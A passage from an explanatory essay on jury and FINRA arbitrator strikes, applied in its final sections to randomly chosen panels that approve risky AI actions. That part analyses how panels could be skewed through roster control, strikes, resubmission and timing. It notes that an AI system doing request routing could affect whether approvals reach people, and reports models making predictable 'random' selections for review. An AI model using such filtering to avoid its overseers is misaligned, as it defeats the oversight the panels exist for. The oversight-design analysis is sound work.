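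McMurdie and colleagues compared the county's juries in 2019, the last normal year with peremptory strikes, and 2022, the first year without them. They measured each group's loss, defined as its percentage of the panel minus its percentage of the jury. The loss of non-white jurors fell by about a third in criminal trials and a sixth in civil trials. The loss of Hispanic jurors fell sharply in criminal trials but rose in civil trials.

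These changes are small in percentage points. In 2019, criminal panels were 76.6% white and criminal juries were 80% white, so non-white representation fell by 3.4 points between panel and jury. Reducing that loss by a third adds just over one point, or about one more non-white juror for every seven juries of 12. In civil trials, reducing the 2019 loss by a sixth adds only about 0.4 points. The number of non-white people on civil juries rose by 15%, or nearly three points, so most of that gain must have come from more diverse panels, not from the end of strikes.

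The county's other figures relate to fears that abolition would lead to deadlocked juries, more convictions or prolonged questioning. The first three rows compare 2022 with 2019, and the other rows compare 2022 with 2018 and 2019 combined. The 2022 conviction figures also include the first months of 2023.

| Maricopa County trials | With strikes | Without strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal juries that could not agree | 6.6% | 6.7% |
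| Criminal mistrials | 5.1% | 1.5% |
| Charges with a guilty verdict, including for a lesser offense | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| Average time to choose a jury | 0.72 days | 0.78 days |
| Average length of a criminal trial | 7.0 days | 7.2 days |
| Prospective jurors needed for each juror seated | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The change in the last row is the easiest to attribute to abolition, because a court that allows no strikes does not need to call extra people to replace those struck. The other results are weaker evidence. The study covers one county and has no control group, and the pandemic, new questionnaires and higher pay for jurors could all have changed who served. The number of criminal juries in the data also fell from 409 to 195, so the cases may have differed. McMurdie, the lead author, had co-written the petition for abolition. He and his colleagues acknowledge the other changes and ask for more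 data. Still, the figures rule out the worst predictions, at least for the first year.

### What Arizona's judges and lawyers think

Judges and trial lawyers in Arizona disagree about the state's abolition of peremptory challenges. Fradella, Spohn and colleagues (2025), in *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona*, surveyed 195 people who work in the state's legal system. Judges supported abolition largely because they thought it more efficient. Trial lawyers objected to losing control over jury selection and believed this loss made trials and outcomes less fair. The two groups also differed on how abolition had affected arguments over challenges for cause and the selection of impartial, representative juries.

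Judges and lawyers both have an interest in the answer, because strikes take up judges' time and give lawyers influence. The survey measured opinions, so it cannot show whether juries became less fair, but a belief that trials are unfair could itself reduce trust in verdicts.

Lawyers also disagree about abolition. KJZZ's *Why defense attorneys are split on Arizona's new jury selection rule* reported in 2022 that prosecutors generally wanted strikes back, while many defense lawyers preferred to leave them abolished. This counts against the claim that abolition mainly hurts defendants. In 2022 the National Institute of Justice awarded $2.7 million to Arizona State University and others for a larger study of how abolition affects jury selection and racial diversity, which may help settle the question.

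### England and the Crown's right to stand jurors by

In England, the Criminal Justice Act 1988 ended the defense's right to peremptory challenges, which by then were limited to three for each defendant. One complaint was that defendants tried together pooled their challenges to reshape the jury. But Parliament let the prosecution keep its old power to make jurors stand by without giving a reason.

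The Attorney General's guidelines now limit that power to two situations. Prosecutors may use it if a juror is plainly unsuitable and the defense agrees, for example when someone who cannot read is about to serve in a trial with complicated documents. They may also use it after an official jury check, in which the authorities search security records for information about panel members. The Attorney General must personally authorize the check, and then the removal. These checks are reserved for terrorism cases and for national security cases in which the court may hear some evidence in private. The guidelines became public in 1978, after a controversy over jury vetting in an official secrets trial.

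The prosecution does not have to tell the defense what it found about a juror it removes. But if a check suggests that a juror may be biased against the defendant, the prosecution should at least give the defense some indication of why. This partly corrects the imbalance in information, but it relies on prosecutors to recognize a bias that would help them. The main restraint on the surviving strike therefore comes from the prosecution's own side, since the Attorney General, who oversees the prosecution service, also writes the guidelines.

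### Canada and R v Chouhan

Canada once had a similar imbalance. For many serious crimes, the prosecution could stand by 48 jurors and strike 4, while the defendant could strike 12. In *R v Bain* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this violated the defendant's right to an impartial tribunal, because a reasonable person could think the prosecution was able to shape the jury in its favor. The court did not require proof that the prosecutor had abused the power. Parliament then gave both sides the same number of strikes.

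In 2018 a jury in Saskatchewan acquitted Gerald Stanley, a white farmer, of killing Colten Boushie, a young Cree man. The defense had reportedly struck every prospective juror who looked Indigenous. Canada's Parliament abolished peremptory challenges for both sides the next year, citing concern about discrimination and public confidence. It also made judges instead of laypeople responsible for deciding challenges for cause, and let judges stand jurors aside to maintain public confidence in the justice system.

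Pardeep Singh Chouhan was due to select a jury for his murder trial on September 19, 2019, the day Canada's abolition of peremptory challenges took effect. He argued that losing these challenges violated his rights to a fair trial and an impartial jury. In *R v Chouhan* (2021), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld abolition and applied it to cases already under way. Most of the judges thought the remaining safeguards, including random selection, challenges for cause and instructions to jurors about bias, were enough. The court disagreed about whether trial judges could use their new power to make a jury more diverse. The ruling is not evidence that abolition made juries fairer.

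### The case for keeping strikes

Many of the strongest objections to abolition come from people who share its aim. Harawa argues in *Complicating Racial Justice Narratives* that abolition may do little for racial justice. He doubts it will change juries much, because panels are already unrepresentative when lawyers first see them. The Maricopa County figures largely support him. In 2019 white people made up about 60% of residents and almost 77% of criminal panels, so most of the gap existed before jury selection began. The census and the court asked about race differently, but this is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Abolition can still be worthwhile if it removes a small part of the problem and has few drawbacks.

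Harawa also expects discrimination to move into other parts of jury selection, particularly challenges for cause, which prosecutors already use disproportionately against Black jurors. This is a real risk, especially in a state that has just encouraged longer questioning. But a judge must approve a challenge for cause, and may refuse. In Maricopa County, the loss of non-white jurors from criminal panels fell, which suggests that prosecutors did not fully replace their peremptory strikes with challenges for cause. Lawyers may have done so in civil trials, where the loss of Hispanic jurors rose, but the data do not show the reason for the rise.

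Defense lawyers worry more about who stays on the jury. Harawa repeats a warning by the legal scholar Charles Ogletree, who wrote in 1994 that without peremptory challenges, defendants would face jurors they had good grounds to think biased but could not remove. A biased juror can promise to be fair, and the judge who decides whether to believe her has biases too. McMurdie and colleagues respond that the rate of deadlocked juries stayed steady, but this is a poor test because 12 jurors who share a prejudice can agree quickly. The slightly lower conviction rate and the smaller gap that Halper and Kashner found between Hispanic and other defendants are better evidence, though neither can rule out harm to a particular defendant.

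The New Jersey State Bar Association (2024) calls cutting the number of strikes without first reforming the rest of jury selection an "erosion of the criminal defendant's substantive rights". Arizona's court partly met this objection by changing the rules on questioning along with those on strikes. A state that abolished strikes but kept brief questioning and easy rehabilitation would give defendants much less in return.

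Harawa's last argument is that defendants have little control over what happens to them in court, and that a strike lets them make at least one decision about who will judge them. The argument does not depend on verdicts, and data cannot refute it. But prospective jurors have a right not to be removed because of their race, and a defendant with strikes usually faces a prosecutor who has them too.

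One of Harawa's alternatives, "asymmetric elimination", would end strikes for prosecutors but keep them for defendants. This would preserve defendants' control and stop prosecutors from striking Black jurors. It would also revive the arrangement Congress chose on paper in 1790. But defense lawyers in Maricopa County struck white people disproportionately, so courts would still need Batson or something like Rule 37 to police the remaining strikes. With no prosecution strikes to offset them, defense strikes could also shift a jury further from the panel than they do now.

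## Striking arbitrators from randomly generated lists

A lawyer choosing jurors has to guess how they will decide, because most jurors serve only once and nobody records how each one voted. Arbitrators in disputes between American investors and their brokers, however, decide case after case, and their awards are public. Almost every brokerage contract sends such disputes to arbitration. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, runs the arbitrations. Its computer draws arbitrators' names at random from a roster, and the two sides then strike some and rank the rest.

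### How FINRA's lists work

The roster has about 8,100 arbitrators, according to a rule filing by FINRA (2026). Those with significant ties to the financial industry are "non-public", and the others are "public". Public arbitrators with enough experience and training can also chair a case. One arbitrator usually decides a claim of up to $100,000, and three decide a larger one. When a customer's claim goes to three arbitrators, the computer generates three lists.

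| List | Names | Strikes for each party |
|---|---|---|
| Public arbitrators qualified to chair | 10 | 4 |
| Public arbitrators | 15 | 6 |
| Non-public arbitrators | 10 | 10 |

The program leaves out anyone with a conflict of interest it can detect. FINRA's staff then look for other conflicts, such as family ties, and replace the names they remove. Both sides receive the lists at the same time, with background on each arbitrator. Each side strikes names and ranks the rest. FINRA combines the rankings and appoints the highest-ranked available person from each list. A customer who wants nobody from the industry can strike all ten non-public names.

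Each separately represented party can strike up to four of the ten potential chairs, so two parties leave at least two. If a brokerage firm and its broker hire different lawyers, their side has twice as many strikes as the customer, and the three parties together can strike all ten.

When a list runs out, FINRA's rules let it appoint another arbitrator at random, and the parties can challenge that arbitrator only for cause. Parties dislike this, and FINRA often lets them agree to a new list instead. In August 2026, FINRA proposed making new lists the standard method. Replacements during a case would usually come from a list of five names with two strikes per side, or three names with one strike per side.

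Since October 2023, FINRA has barred strikes in cases that brokers bring only to erase a complaint from their public record. It draws three specially trained arbitrators at random for these cases. The broker's firm often has little reason to oppose erasing the complaint, so strikes would in effect have been one-sided.

### Measuring an arbitrator's leaning

Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025), in *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, studied 4,699 disputes between customers and financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. Customers asked for a median of $240,000 and received, on average, 53% of what they asked for. To measure each arbitrator's leaning, the researchers split the result of a case into parts:

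share of the claim awarded = effect of the case's details + effect of the place + effect of the year + effect of the arbitrator + error

The details included the allegations, the financial products, the size of the claim and the adviser's record. An arbitrator who awards less than others in similar cases counts as industry-friendly, whether or not those awards are correct.

The formula explains 19% of the variation in awards without the arbitrator's identity and 55% with it. About half of that increase is spurious, because adding thousands of names to a formula improves its fit even if the names mean nothing. When the researchers shuffled arbitrators among cases at random, the formula still explained 37%. After they corrected the individual estimates for noise, substantial differences between arbitrators remained. An arbitrator who is one standard deviation more industry-friendly awards 14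 percentage points less, or $33,600 on the median claim.

For 536 cases, the researchers also had the full lists from which the parties had chosen. Arbitrators who gave below-average awards were about 50% more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average ones. If both sides were equally good at striking, each would remove the arbitrators who favored its opponent, and leaning either way would not improve an arbitrator's chance of being chosen.

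The 50% figure comes from arbitrators who had chaired cases and made at least five awards. Among all the listed arbitrators whose leaning the researchers could estimate, the effect was less than half as strong and only marginally significant. Egan and colleagues attribute this to measurement error, since a leaning is hard to estimate from a few awards. But firms also find such a leaning hard to detect, so they may really have less of an advantage with newer arbitrators.

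Other results suggest that knowledge of arbitrators matters. Customers whose lawyers belonged to a specialist investors' bar association got arbitrators whose awards were about eight points higher than those of arbitrators for customers without lawyers. Having a lawyer from outside the association made no clear difference. Parties could strike as many names as they liked until 2007, and the firms' advantage fell by more than half when FINRA limited them to four per list. The evidence that experienced firms choose better than inexperienced ones is weak, because the difference nearly disappears once the researchers account for the type of case.

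### How one side gains from equal strikes

Suppose a list has ten arbitrators, who would award 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the same claim. A random choice among them gives an average award of 55%. If the firm and the customer each have four strikes and know every arbitrator's leaning, the firm removes the four most generous and the customer removes the four least generous. The remaining two would award 50% and 60%, so the average is still 55%.

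When only the firm knows the arbitrators' leanings, it still strikes the four most generous, but the customer strikes at random. The customer's strikes then make no difference on average, and the expected award falls to 35%, the average of the six lowest. Real arbitrators differ much less than this, but the firm gains in the same way.

### Why the whole roster may drift

Arbitrators earn about $1,200 for a typical case and nothing for being on the roster. In the example, the arbitrator who would award 70% never gets work when only the firm knows the arbitrators' leanings. If she lowers her awards to 55%, the firm will instead strike the arbitrator who would award 60%, and he then has a reason to lower his. If arbitrators cared only about fees, this would continue until everyone gave the lowest possible award.

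Egan and colleagues assume that arbitrators also dislike giving awards they think unfair. In their model, each arbitrator chooses how generous to be so as to maximize

chance of being chosen × (fee − θ × gap between her award and the one she thinks fair)

where θ measures how much she minds the gap. They set θ so that the model would reproduce a rise of about five points in awards after the 2007 limit on strikes.

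They estimate that if FINRA assigned arbitrators without any input from the parties, the average award would rise from 53% to 61% of the claim. That increase is worth about $60,000 on the average claim and about $19,000 on the median claim. Roughly 60% of the difference comes from firms striking better than customers, and 40% comes from the roster's drift in firms' favor. A customer who hires an expert can strike as well as the firm, but still has to choose from arbitrators who have adapted to the typical customer.

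The model also gives estimates for other changes to the system.

| Change | Estimated effect on the average award |
|---|---|
| Six strikes instead of four, from ten names | 6 points lower |
| 15 names instead of ten, with four strikes | 3.7 points higher |
| 15 names with six strikes | 0.7 points lower |
| Double the arbitrators' fee | 6 points lower |
| Cut the fee by a quarter | About 1 point higher |
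| Remove arbitrators' career incentives but keep strikes | About 1 point higher |

FINRA adopted the combination of 15 names and six strikes for its public list in 2017. The result in the last row is surprising, since drift supposedly hurts customers by more than three points. The likely explanation is that arbitrators who follow their own views differ more from one another, so a firm gains more from each strike. In the model, customers therefore benefit far more from ending strikes than from ending arbitrators' incentive to please firms.

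The evidence for drift is weaker than the evidence for better striking. The researchers can observe which names the parties chose, but they have to infer what arbitrators would award if they did not want more work. That inference relies heavily on what happened after 2007, when the financial crisis may also have changed the disputes. The model also treats every customer as uninformed, although some hire specialists. Its benchmark is what arbitrators consider fair, which may not be neutral, since about 40% of them have worked in the industry.

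Brokerage firms object that a system friendlier to customers would attract frivolous claims. Egan and colleagues estimate that a weak claim now brings in only $2,150 on average, before the costs of arbitration, so customers have little reason to file one. They also find that low awards discourage customers with good claims.

### Leggett v. Wells Fargo

These estimates assume that the parties receive a random list. In *Leggett v. Wells Fargo*, investors alleged that FINRA had secretly agreed to keep certain names off one lawyer's lists.

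The dispute began with an earlier case. In 2011 three arbitrators ordered the brokerage firm Merrill Lynch to pay about $520,000 to a couple named Postell. Merrill's lawyer, Terry Weiss, had accused the arbitrators of bias during the hearing. FINRA dropped all three from its roster that summer. It reinstated them a year later, after a critical article in Bloomberg prompted senior managers to listen to the recordings. Gerold (2022) writes in *The Report of the Independent Review of FINRA's Dispute Resolution Services* that the staff involved denied that the award influenced the removals.

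In 2017 Brian Leggett and his company claimed more than $1 million from Wells Fargo, which Weiss now represented. One of the three arbitrators, Fred Pinckney, was on the list of 35 names. Weiss asked FINRA to remove Pinckney for bias, citing the Postell case and Pinckney's criticism of him in the Bloomberg article. Weiss also said someone had told him that "none of the Postell arbitrators would have the opportunity to serve" on his cases.

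Leggett's lawyer asked whether FINRA had a secret agreement with Weiss. FINRA removed Pinckney the next day without answering, so Wells Fargo did not have to use a strike to do so. A month later, FINRA wrote that no such agreement had existed. The arbitrators who heard the case rejected Leggett's claim in 2019 and ordered him to pay $51,000 of Wells Fargo's costs.

In January 2022 Judge Belinda Edwards of a Georgia trial court threw out the award. She found that Wells Fargo and Weiss had manipulated the selection, and that FINRA gave Weiss's clients lists with at least three names missing. BrokeAndBroker's *Georgia Court of Appeals Reverses Leggett v. Wells Fargo* (2022) quotes her objection to letting one lawyer "secretly red line the neutral list". She gave four other grounds, including perjured testimony.

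Weiss denied having any agreement. He said he had only warned FINRA that he would challenge or strike the three arbitrators if they came up again, and that an employee had told him he could. Wells Fargo's lawyers said the company had known of no agreement and had ranked Pinckney, rather than striking him, both times he appeared on its lists after 2012.

FINRA commissioned an outside review from a law firm, led by Christopher Gerold, a former state securities regulator. His team held 29 interviews, examined more than 150,000 documents and concluded that there had been no agreement. The best evidence came from FINRA's records, because its software requires staff to give a reason whenever they remove a name. The three arbitrators had appeared five times on lists in Weiss's cases. Only two of these appearances came after July 2012, when Weiss said the conversation took place, but neither should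 have happened if the arbitrators were being automatically excluded.

The reviewers could not determine what was said in that conversation. FINRA's phone records went back only to 2014. Weiss told the reviewers he could not remember whom he had spoken to, but Wells Fargo's lawyers said he had named one manager to them and later a different one. Bill Singer, the lawyer who writes BrokeAndBroker, found the report "wholly unpersuasive" and thought it failed to answer the judge's findings.

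In August 2022 the Georgia Court of Appeals reversed Edwards's decision 3–0, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo wins appeal of controversial court decision* (2022). The court held that Wells Fargo had simply asked for Pinckney's removal, that both sides had been able to argue the point, and that FINRA's director had the power to grant the request. Pinckney's name had been on the original list, so the court saw no sign of a secret exclusion in this case. It did not decide whether an agreement existed, because the investors had not shown that one affected their arbitration.

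The review did find weaknesses in the procedures surrounding the random draw. FINRA's rules did not mention that staff could remove names before sending out a list. Its offices also applied the conflict test differently. Staff in the Southeast dropped arbitrators who had any account with the firm involved, even a bank account, while some other offices counted only securities accounts. No outsider had examined the algorithm since 2006.

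FINRA filed its first rule change that September. The president of the investors' bar association called it a "first step" toward transparency, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Takes ‘First Step’ to Improve Arbitrator Selection Process* (2022). FINRA's rules now disclose the staff check. Bressler's *Changes to FINRA Arbitrator Selection Process* describes another correction to the draw. Arbitrators qualified to chair could appear on two lists, while other public arbitrators could appear on only one, so the program now gives the others two chances to be selected for the public list.

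### What depends on fees and reappointment

A better-informed party can gain from strikes whenever decision-makers differ in their leanings, whether or not they earn fees or hope to serve again. Public records can increase this advantage, because a firm with many cases can use the same research repeatedly. FINRA already gives customers the case numbers of each listed arbitrator's past disputes. A customer could in principle use these to estimate the arbitrators' leanings, as the researchers did, but hardly anyone would do so for a single dispute.

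Drift requires decision-makers who want to be chosen again and expect a party to notice how they decide. Jurors have little reason to adapt, and neither do salaried judges who are assigned cases at random. Drift could occur without fees, though. FINRA advertises arbitration as a way to build networks and gain experience, and some people would want the work for those reasons alone. Egan and colleagues also cite a theoretical study of bankruptcy judges, who might favor debtors to attract more cases because debtors can choose where to file. Flat pay would therefore weaken drift but might not end it.

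Which way arbitrators drift depends on which parties have information about them. Earlier research on disputes between unions and employers, who both know the arbitrators well, suggested that competition for work makes arbitrators more alike and less biased. Higher fees would strengthen that competitive pressure too, so the same pay rise could make awards fairer in labor disputes and less fair in customer disputes.

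Whoever controls the roster can create a similar incentive. A strike keeps an arbitrator off one case, but the three Postell arbitrators could not get any new FINRA cases for about a year. Other arbitrators could not know FINRA's reasons, but those who read the Bloomberg article learned that three colleagues had ruled against the country's largest brokerage and then disappeared from the roster.

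## Who could filter randomly chosen approvers of AI actions

A company could borrow FINRA's method to decide whose consent an AI system needs before taking a risky action. It would keep a roster of approvers, draw a few at random for each request and perhaps let interested parties strike some of them. No company or government is known to have tried this, so predictions about how it would work rest on an analogy with juries and arbitration. One important difference is that a trial has two opposing sides, while a request for approval may have only one interested party.

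### How people approve AI actions in 2026

Today the approver is usually the person who gave the AI system its task. OpenAI (2026) describes one example, Codex, an AI agent that writes and runs software inside a sandbox that limits which files it can change and which sites it can reach. If a task requires more access, Codex asks the user, who can approve the action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Administrators can set rules that users cannot override, and Codex can log each approval decision.

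Many approval requests now go to a second AI agent instead of a person when automatic review is on. The agent can approve low-risk actions, and riskier ones if the user has authorized them clearly enough. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the same actions still need approval.

In August 2026 Anthropic made automated review the default for individual and team subscribers to its coding agent. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

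Anthropic's main argument for the change is that people had largely stopped reviewing. Users approved 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The company also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one routine request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the program blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

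Anthropic sells the product. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so owners of real projects might be more careful. The decline over a session might also be partly a selection effect, if the testers who got through 50 requests were the ones who clicked fastest. But even if people did much better than these testers, they would still approve most dangerous commands.

When the agent presents a whole plan, users reject it 39% of the time. Many of these rejections are probably requests for changes rather than safety objections. Still, people seem to read a few important proposals more closely than a stream of small ones, which favors using a panel only for major decisions.

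A company could hardly have people approve every action its AI takes. Fortune (2026) reported that the technology chief of the betting company DraftKings told a conference, "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops." *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls it impossible for people to approve every step in a long chain of actions, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen by the action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency stops and rollbacks may not work once an agent has done something irreversible. Prior approval therefore matters most for irreversible actions.

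The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems but lets the organizations that use them choose the overseers. Under Article 14, companies must design "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, so that people can understand, override and stop them. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the act requires a second person only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face. Two competent people must then separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can exempt the police and border authorities.

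The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but otherwise lets them organize it as they like. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organizational chart and assume that is enough.

Neither duty applies yet, because amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The rules will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2, 2027, and to systems built into products from August 2, 2028, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

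### Proposals to choose overseers by lot

Most proposals for using random selection to govern AI would use it to set general policy. DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, wants people from all walks of life, chosen by lottery, to deliberate until a large majority agrees. A similar call in Fortune (2023) mentioned Meta's forums, where about 6,000 randomly selected users discussed rules on cyberbullying. Members of such an assembly debate rules for many cases, whereas an approver would say yes or no to one action, perhaps within hours.

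Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, comes closer to the approver's job, although he writes about politics, not AI. He responds to critics who fear that elites would manipulate randomly chosen citizens more easily than they manipulate officials. Bagg thinks most proposals are wrong to have these citizens write laws, because that work is so open-ended, and would rather have them oversee people in power. Deciding whether to approve a single action is a narrow form of oversight. But a narrow task protects approvers only from manipulation while they decide, and an interested party might prefer to influence who serves as an approver.

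### What each party could control

| Party | Influence over who decides | Closest counterpart in jury selection |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Sets the list of actions that need approval, the roster and the eligibility rules, and can dismiss approvers | Legislatures and officials who decide who can be summoned |
| The unit that wants the action | Times the request, claims conflicts of interest, resubmits after a refusal | A party that challenges jurors for cause |
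| The software supplier | Runs the draw | The court office that runs the random draw |
| Government | Grants or withholds security clearances | English officials who check jurors' security records |
| Approvers | Recuse themselves | Jurors who ask the court to excuse them |
| An AI system with scheduling or routing work | Affects when a request reaches people, or whether it does | Court staff who decide when to call a panel |
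| People whom a bad approval would harm | Usually none | A party without strikes |

Suppose 30% of a large roster would refuse a particular request, and all three approvers on a panel must agree. A random panel would approve it 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Each party in the table could change that figure without breaking the rules of the draw.

Management has the most lasting influence. If 60 of the 200 people on a roster would refuse a request, removing 30 of them raises the chance of approval from 34% to 56%. This affects every similar request from then on, whereas a strike affects only one case. Management could do this with an eligibility rule instead of dismissing people. It can reasonably exclude someone who would refuse every request whatever the evidence. A rule against people with "negative attitudes to automation" would go much further and resemble death qualification.

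Management can also reduce the number of decisions that reach a panel. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is a sensible way to save people's time, but someone has to judge which agents are reliable. If that person is a manager who wants faster approvals, the panel may be left with few decisions to review.

An employee who refuses a request may also worry about losing her job. For companies that manage workers through apps, the EU's Platform Work Directive (on EUR-Lex) requires that the people who oversee automated decisions have the authority to override those decisions, and that the law protect them from dismissal, discipline and "other adverse treatment" for doing their work. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to pass the necessary laws.

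The directive also protects platform workers in a way that would suit approvers. If a worker presents facts suggesting that the platform dismissed him for using his rights, the platform must prove that it had another reason. Under Batson, the burden of proof never moves to the lawyer who made the strike. A similar rule for approvers would have to specify whether removing an approver from the roster counts as adverse treatment, since a company could do that without changing her job or pay.

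An outsider could also manage the roster, as Michigan's Secretary of State did for the commission that draws the state's electoral districts. According to The Fulcrum, citizens applied by postcard, the Secretary screened them for minimum qualifications, and a random draw picked equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, plus several independents. An outside official has less reason to favor a company's projects, but also knows less about who is competent to judge them.

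The unit that wants the action can choose when to ask. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 95% after 50 requests. If three such people decided independently, all three would approve a dangerous command 57% of the time when fresh and 86% of the time when tired. Panel members with one serious decision would probably do better than these testers, but the unit could still gain by sending its request at the end of a busy quarter or in a week when a known skeptic is away.

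The unit could also claim that an approver has a conflict of interest. This would work like a challenge for cause, or like Wells Fargo's request to remove an arbitrator in the Leggett case, and would not use up a strike. In a small company, conflicts are easy to find because nearly everyone has worked with the requester or competed with her for money.

Resubmission may be the simplest method, since it requires no knowledge of the approvers. If each refusal leads to a new random panel, a request with a 34% chance of approval has a 57% chance of passing within two attempts, 72% within three and 92% within six.

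The software supplier usually has no stake in a particular request, although it wants its customer to renew the contract. Unintended flaws, such as the uneven odds in FINRA's program, are more likely than favoritism.

The government can filter approvers when an action concerns classified material, because only people with security clearances can review it. Suppose 30% of the whole roster would refuse a request, but only 10% of cleared people would. Three cleared approvers drawn at random would all approve it 73% of the time. This difference could arise without any plan if cleared people mostly come from fields that favor such projects. Making a named official responsible for each refused clearance, as England does for security checks on jurors, would at least leave a record, even if the reason had to stay secret.

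Approvers can change the panel by stepping aside, even if nobody intends it, as happens when jurors are excused for hardship. An approver might step aside because she has a conflict of interest or a heavy workload, or because she doesn't want to be the one who stops a colleague's project. If a third of those who would refuse the action stepped aside and everyone else stayed, the chance of approval would rise from 34% to 47%. A company could limit this by asking about conflicts before it tells approvers what the action is. Some conflicts become clear only from the details, though, so it would still need a way to excuse people later.

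### When an AI system does the routing

An AI system can influence its approvers only if someone gives it work that affects them, as some designs do. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), an uncertain AI agent can request human input, and a program called an orchestrator decides whether to pass the request to a person. The operator can also specify actions that always need review. For a panel, these fixed triggers are safer because they leave the program no discretion over whether anyone is asked.

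Scheduling software can also filter approvers. If its operator has set it to minimize delays, it will tend to favor those who answer quickly, and they may be the ones who read least.

An AI model is also a poor source of randomness. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, told four models to randomly choose about 1% of customer requests, each with a long identification number, for human review. In a batch of 1,008 requests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol selected nine, close to the target, while the other three models selected four, two and none.

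GPT-6 Sol's choices were far from random. In a second batch of 1,008 requests, it selected 17, all among the 18 with identification numbers in the lowest 1% of the possible range. Anyone who knew this pattern could have predicted almost every choice, but an auditor who checked only the selection rate would have seen little wrong.

The models did much better when the researchers attached a random number to each request. Six of the 1,008 numbers fell in the lowest 1%, and all four models selected those six and very few others. Six is a small sample, but the result supports the researchers' advice to generate random numbers in trusted code and give them to the model. A company could go further and have ordinary code make the whole draw.

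### What strikes would do to a panel of approvers

People who would suffer from a bad approval usually have no say in who decides. A customer whose records an AI system is about to delete, for example, probably doesn't know about the request. So if the requesting unit could strike approvers, the strikes would be one-sided unless someone else could also strike approvers on the public's behalf.

One-sided strikes sharply reduce the chance of a refusal when the requester knows how people lean. If 30% of the pool would refuse and a single approver is drawn, one strike cuts the chance of a refusal from 30% to 9%, because the first two people drawn would both have to be refusers. A second strike cuts it to 2.7%, because the first three would all have to be refusers.

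Larger panels offer little protection. If the company draws six names and the requester strikes three, the request fails under a unanimity rule only when at least four of the six would refuse. If the company draws nine names and the requester and an opponent each strike three, the requester removes people who would refuse and the opponent removes people who would approve. The remaining three all approve whenever no more than three of the original nine would refuse. The binomial distribution gives the probabilities for both cases, and for a rule that requires only two votes out of three.

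| Votes needed | Random panel | Requester strikes three of six | Each side strikes three of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 34% | 93% | 73% |
| Two of three | 78% | 99% | 90% |

The requester's three strikes raise the chance of approval about as much as being allowed to submit the same request six times. Adding an opponent with equal strikes helps, but the chance of approval stays far from 34%, because equal strikes again remove a larger share of the minority.

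As Flanagan's model would predict, equal strikes favor approval under a unanimity rule even when the roster is evenly divided. A random panel of three people would then approve 12.5% of the time, while a panel left after each side struck three of nine candidates would approve 25% of the time. If 70% of the roster would refuse, the rates are 2.7% and 2.5%, so the opponent gains almost nothing. A public advocate with her own strikes would therefore be a weak remedy for the requester's strikes, and giving nobody strikes would protect refusals better.

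If a company bans strikes, one approver who objects to everything could stop every request that comes to her. Requiring two approvals out of three would solve that problem, but it would also let the request in the example pass 78% of the time without any strikes. The company has to decide how many refusals should stop an action before it can tell whether strikes do harm or good.

### Predicting how an approver will decide

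These figures assume that the requester knows how each approver would decide. Software might predict those decisions fairly well, since the best model in Murthy and colleagues' experiment got about four in five mock jurors' votes right.

Suppose 30% of potential approvers are refusers, and a requester can tell refusers from non-refusers with 80% accuracy. One approver is drawn at random, and she may strike that person once and get a random replacement. The first person is a refuser she fails to spot 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2). She strikes the first person, rightly or wrongly, 38% of the time, and 30% of the replacements are refusers, which adds another 11%. A refuser therefore decides about 17% of the time, roughly halfway between the 30% of a random draw and the 9% she could achieve with perfect knowledge.

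Overall accuracy can be misleading here, because someone who always predicted approval would be right 70% of the time but would identify no refusers.

Votes on real requests might also be harder to predict, because a model would have no earlier votes on a new request to learn from. But a company's own software may log every approval decision its staff make, while a trial lawyer has no comparable record for jurors. Requesters could use the records of approvers who serve often, as brokerage firms seem to have done with arbitrators.

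Management controls those logs, and the unit that wants the action may be able to get them. A company could hide past votes from requesters, delete them after a time, or have people serve so rarely that no useful record builds up. Each measure would also make it harder for an auditor to tell whether someone was manipulating the panel.

### A draw that outsiders can check

A company can let others verify its draw by fixing the roster and the selection formula before it obtains a random number. It first publishes the formula, which turns the number into names, and a digital fingerprint of the roster, a short code that would change if anyone altered the list. It then takes the number from a source that no party controls, such as a public lottery held afterward. Anyone with the roster can repeat the calculation and get the same names. The formula should also produce an ordered list of replacements,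 so that nobody has to choose a substitute when an approver is ill.

The method takes time and conflicts with secrecy. If the whole roster is public, a requester can research everyone on it in advance. An auditor who has promised confidentiality could check the draw instead, but then everyone else must trust the auditor.

Verifying the draw also doesn't protect against a doctored roster. If names are missing from the roster, as the investors in the Leggett case alleged of one lawyer's lists, even a random draw will exclude those people. The roster therefore needs its own record of who joined, who left and why.

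### One panel for each request

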